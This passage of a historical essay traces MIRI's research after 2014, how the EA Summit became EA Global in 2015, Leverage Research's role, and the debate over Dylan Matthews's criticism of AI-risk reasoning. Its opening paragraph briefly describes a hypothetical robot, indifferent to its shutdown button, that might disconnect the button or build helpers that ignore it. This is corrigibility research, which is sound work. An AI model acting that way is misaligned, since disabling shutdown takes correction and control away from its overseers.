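With the first pair of figures, θ is 0.90 − 0.99, or −0.09, so both outcomes are worth 0.90. The robot gains nothing by pressing the button or guarding it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it might disconnect it or build helpers that ignore it. A further attempt often had no solution, and Yudkowsky called the problem open. Steinhardt may have been right that it was too early to work on the problem, but his simple program would not have solved it.

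### What became of the programme

MIRI published an overview of its technical research problems in late 2014, as Muehlhauser had promised in June. The extract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* calls it vital to find a way for AI to learn what to value, the kind of problem Steinhardt had preferred. One reader wrote that they were starting to find claims about AI more plausible, partly because MIRI had become better at explaining itself.

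Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 for GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation. That August, MIRI told effective altruists in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) that if they strongly disagreed with its view of AI's future, they should work on something else and not donate "just in case". MIRI based its case on the risk being likely, so someone who thought the risk was remote had no reason to give.

Scott Garrabrant at MIRI developed logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. MIRI considered it serious progress on at least two of its main problems. MIRI also began a second research programme in 2016. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk at that year's EA Global, starts from the idea that advanced AI may have a lot in common with present-day machine learning. MIRI kept its 2014 agenda and divided its researchers'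 time between the two programmes.

MIRI made a larger change in 2024, when Malo Bourgon, who had helped to run its workshops in 2013, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would turn towards policy and public outreach. One reader welcomed this and thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time unless AI development slowed down, but wondered whether people hired for their technical skill could do such different work. Ten years earlier, Muehlhauser had planned to leave outreach to others. MIRI has since added the line "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence" above his 2014 plan on its website.

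Some of the predictions from 2013 and 2014 can now be checked. At the October meeting, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks, which learn from examples and are hard to interpret, had "lost". Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around", and today's strongest AI systems are neural networks. They answer questions in ordinary English, as Steinhardt and Amodei had thought plausible. Yudkowsky had expected a goal-free system that could do this to need decades of Friendly AI research, and today's systems arrived without it. But they now carry out long tasks on their own, so they are not the goal-free kind he had in mind. Developers put them to use before anyone properly understood how they worked, much as he had predicted.

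AI systems now write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, so Muehlhauser's "if not sooner" looks like a better forecast than the second half of the century. This progress doesn't settle whether a much more capable AI would be deadly. Yudkowsky still thinks it would be. At a debate in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody can see, everyone dies. The philosopher Max More answered that too much caution could also threaten humanity's survival. Anders Sandberg, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, thought the danger was real but hoped that several imperfect layers of defence might be enough.

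## How the summit became EA Global in 2015

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had taken over the conference series by December 2014, about four months after the summit. That month, Niel Bowerman asked for donations to CEA's outreach project in *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!* The project's plans for 2015 included EA Global, which he called "a reimagining of last year's EA Summit". Most people probably heard of the change only in 2015, when the organisers announced that they were "now calling" the summit Effective Altruism Global.

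Anders agrees that Leverage handed the series to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and that CEA renamed it. Neither he nor Bowerman said who proposed the handover. CEA's *Our history* says CEA began running EA Global in 2015, but mentions neither Leverage nor the earlier summits.

Effective Altruism Outreach, the CEA team that worked on EA Global, had three people at the start of 2015, and CEA was then a federation of five largely autonomous teams, according to *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*. Kerry Vaughan led the work on EA Global. Tyler Alterman of Leverage worked so closely with the team that Bowerman wrote he "practically feels like part of the team". Vaughan also regularly consulted two people he called Nevin and Cathleen, who had apparently worked on the earlier summits.

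The conference was part of a publicity campaign. The team wanted £139,000 for the year, mostly to promote books by Peter Singer and the philosopher William MacAskill, hold the conference and start a fund for new projects. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* came out on 28 July 2015, three days before the first event, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*.

At first the team planned to hold conferences on three continents on the same weekend. Vaughan thought that this would impress outsiders, let people in different places follow each other's sessions, and take up less staff time. One reader suggested spreading them out so that people could hear about one before the next began. In the end the organisers did spread them over a month:

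- Google's campus in Mountain View, California, 31 July to 2 August
- Melbourne, 14 to 16 August
- Oxford University's Saïd Business School, 28 to 30 August

Bowerman had mainly worried that too few people would buy tickets and the conference would lose a lot of money. The team later reported that total attendance was 400% higher than at the 2014 summit. If the summit drew the 175 people its organisers expected, that would be about 875 across the three events, possibly counting some people twice.

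Other people worried about CEA's growing power. In the comments on Bowerman's appeal, one reader asked whether CEA might become a single point of failure for the movement. Another gave its apparent takeover of the summit as a possible example, but thought the takeover made sense if the conference would not have happened otherwise. Bowerman accepted that there was a risk and said CEA was changing its governance to make it easier for projects to leave.

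A third reader feared that "something weird" might happen at one of several events and damage the movement's reputation, and thought this had been a real risk in 2014 too. Vaughan replied that holding more events made an incident more likely but less harmful, because people could treat it as a local failure.

### Leverage's reasons and its critics

In a 2019 post, Larissa Hesketh-Rowe gave Leverage's reasons for running the conferences. She had run CEA in 2018 and had recently joined Leverage, but she had not worked at Leverage at the time of the summits.

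By Hesketh-Rowe's account, Leverage's leaders decided other organisations would not do enough to build the movement. They also thought people worried too much about branding and growing too fast. So they acted unilaterally, running conferences and allying with people who wanted faster growth. She called this a mistake and said Leverage should have kept trying to work with the others, even though earlier attempts had failed.

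Her account is more believable because she was admitting a fault on her employer's behalf. "Unilateral" probably means that Leverage went ahead without first agreeing with GiveWell, MIRI and CEA on how the movement should grow. It can't mean that Leverage held the summits alone, since it expected staff from GiveWell, MIRI and both of CEA's projects in 2014. By that December, CEA was itself raising money for growth, so Leverage had less reason to keep the conference.

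The conferences also came up in a dispute over whether Leverage had been worth the time and money spent on it. *Leverage Research*, a critical review posted on the EA Forum in 2018, listed the two summits among Leverage's larger outputs, but also counted more than 100 person-years of work since 2011 and $2.02 million of spending from 2012 to 2016. Anders replied that even if Leverage's research were worthless, its movement-building made it better than an average charity.

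One reader guessed that only about 3% of Leverage's effort had gone into that work. The reader argued that Leverage might have taken more from the movement than it gave if more than 3% of its staff would otherwise have worked for EA organisations. The argument assumes that an hour spent organising a summit was worth about as much as an hour of other EA work. It could have been worth far more if people met collaborators or donors there, but neither Anders nor the reader had an estimate of that.

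More recently, a critic on the forum called Leverage a cult that had infiltrated the movement, citing the summits and Leverage's help with the first EA Global events. Leverage did help in 2015, but Vaughan was in charge and worked for CEA. The critic also called the summits the first EA conferences of any kind, but another reader pointed out that Giving What We Can's weekends in Wales came earlier. A separate event in 2018 reused the name "EA Summit". Anders planned to speak there, though Leverage was not officially presenting anything.

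### AI at the Google event

MIRI's staff gave four talks across the 2014 retreat and summit. AI risk had a much more famous advocate in 2015, when MIRI announced Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, as the keynote speaker for EA Global.

Musk joined a panel on 1 August with Bostrom, Nate Soares and Stuart Russell. Soares had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, and Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written a widely used AI textbook. Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute moderated. In *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question*, Dewey asked the movement for questions about effective altruism, "astronomical stakes" and AI.

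One person asked whether AI safety was shorter of money or of researchers. Another asked why there was so little discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. A third asked why an AI only as good as all the world's AI researchers together should produce a sudden leap in AI when those researchers had not.

It is unclear which of these Dewey used. Jeff Kaufman, who spoke at the event, later indexed its recordings in *EA Global Videos* (2015) and marked the panel's recording as missing. The index lists about thirty sessions, and only three were clearly about AI or existential risk: the panel, a talk by Bostrom called "Astronomical Stakes", and a session on how to make a difference to existential risk. Yudkowsky was on a panel about communicating complex ideas, billed as the author of the fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Anders spoke in a session on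 prioritisation research.

Global poverty had its own session with three speakers, including Kaufman, who published a version of his talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He had expected to be on a panel, learned about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, and skipped lunch to write it. He said the mix-up was his own fault.

### Matthews's criticism

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, spoke on a panel about the media at the Google event. On 10 August he published an article saying that he came away worried. NextBillion's extract, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), begins with Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, telling the audience that they were all trying to save the world.

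Matthews thought a movement that had begun mostly with global poverty was turning towards computer science research to prevent an AI catastrophe. He called the AI panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). He blamed the shift partly on the dominance of white men from the technology industry in the movement, and wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that their own subject was the best way to save the world.

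Matthews also objected that the reasoning he had heard could justify almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) quotes a passage in which people told him that even a minute reduction in AI risk would do more good than fighting poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. In the extract published by Philanthropy Daily (2015), some called ending world poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

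The result again depends on a change in risk too small for anyone to measure. If 10<sup>52</sup> future lives are at stake, a $1,000 donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10<sup>40</sup> saves a trillion lives on average, while one that lowers it by one in 10<sup>60</sup> saves almost nobody.

### The replies

Ryan Carey replied the next day in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as a reason to donate, and that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years before. A commenter who had also heard the argument at the conference answered that Matthews had attributed it to people there, not to MIRI.

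Carey thought someone unsure about the risk from AI should put the probability nearer 50% than one in 10<sup>50</sup>. But a person can be unsure whether AI is dangerous and still be confident that a particular $1,000 will not prevent a disaster.

MIRI gave a better answer in a post published the day the Oxford event opened. The post quoted Yudkowsky's view that any small contribution to a large project will have a tiny chance of deciding the outcome. This is a problem only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success. Suppose $1 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Each $1,000 then lowers it by one in 100 million on average. That is small but far larger than one in 10<sup>40</sup>, and people can debate it by asking whether the research is likely to work.

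MIRI used the same distinction to explain Bostrom's remark on the panel that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk. Matthews and others took this to mean that the risk itself was speculative. Bostrom told MIRI he meant that any one person in the audience was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, and compared this to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

Carey had used the same comparison, quoting Wiblin's estimate that one volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging a US presidential election. People don't usually call volunteering irrational because the odds are long. But past elections give some idea of how often a few votes matter, and there was no similar record for AI safety research.

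One commenter asked Carey for evidence that human-level AI would lead to something far more powerful, and that people could change the outcome for the better. Carey found the second question harder to answer. He listed some theoretical results, millions in donations, dozens of supportive AI experts and meetings with governments, but admitted that none of this yet showed how to make AI friendly. He thought there was a reasonable chance that a young and growing field would find out how.

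Carey also argued that people can care about extinction without valuing future lives as highly as present ones. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as today's population, and each person in them counts for a tenth as much as someone alive now, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone alive. This avoids the enormous numbers that Matthews objected to, though it still treats people who might never be born as having some claim on those living now.

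Matthews had also suggested that AI safety research could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Carey replied that some of the work was forecasting or politics, and that researchers could choose which parts of AI to advance. He said that Russell had recently recommended more work on "reverse reinforcement learning", which probably meant methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour, and less on fine-tuning neural networks. Carey's reply answers the claim that all safety work is self-defeating, but a particular project could still make AI more powerful.

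Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA accepted more of the criticism. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they wrote that dismissing the suffering of poor people was "not defensible", and agreed that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse. But they said members focused on AI were a minority, and that the AI panel had directly followed a featured talk by Jacquelline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to causes such as education and renewable energy. Global poverty had been the most popular cause in the movement's 2014 survey, according to the EA Forum history.

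In *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves that the best way to save*, published in December, Wiblin (2015) disputed the remark about computer science. He said that the first people to take AI risk seriously were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers, and that he had been studying genetics and economics. This weakens Matthews's explanation of where the idea came from, but a conference at Google could still have given the idea an unusually receptive audience.

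### What the summit did not cause

The 2014 summit gave EA Global a model to copy and people to ask for advice. MIRI was already a regular guest, so AI would probably have been on the programme anyway. Events outside the conferences did more to make it prominent. According to the EA Forum history, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* got many effective altruists interested in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, founded in March 2014, held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

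Musk then gave the institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift equaled about five years of their combined budgets. The institute had already awarded $7 million, most of it Musk's, before the Google event, according to the EA Forum's *July Open Thread*. CEA's outreach team approached Musk that year, which may help explain why he came to speak.

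Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of MIRI in 2012, also changed his mind. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the potential risks of advanced AI first.

### Later conferences

More than 1,000 people attended EA Global in Berkeley in August 2016, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). That year, CEA also began helping local organisers run smaller conferences called EA Global X. By CEA's count, people made about five times as many connections at its events in 2022 as in 2021.

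In *Mistakes we've made*, last updated in January 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admitted that EA Global had lacked strong material in 2015 and 2016 on animal advocacy, a different cause from the one Matthews had defended. It said that none of the organisers worked in that area and that they had not taken enough advice from people who did. The Google event fell on the same weekend as the National Animal Rights Conference, as a reader complained when the dates were announced. The organisers' late decision to serve meat started another argument.

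CEA hired a consultant on animal advocacy in 2017, and from 2018 it asked a panel of experts from different causes to advise on the conference programme. But CEA's 2018 edition of the *Effective Altruism Handbook* gave far more attention to AI than to any other cause, and CEA later said it had presented some of its staff's views as those of the whole movement.
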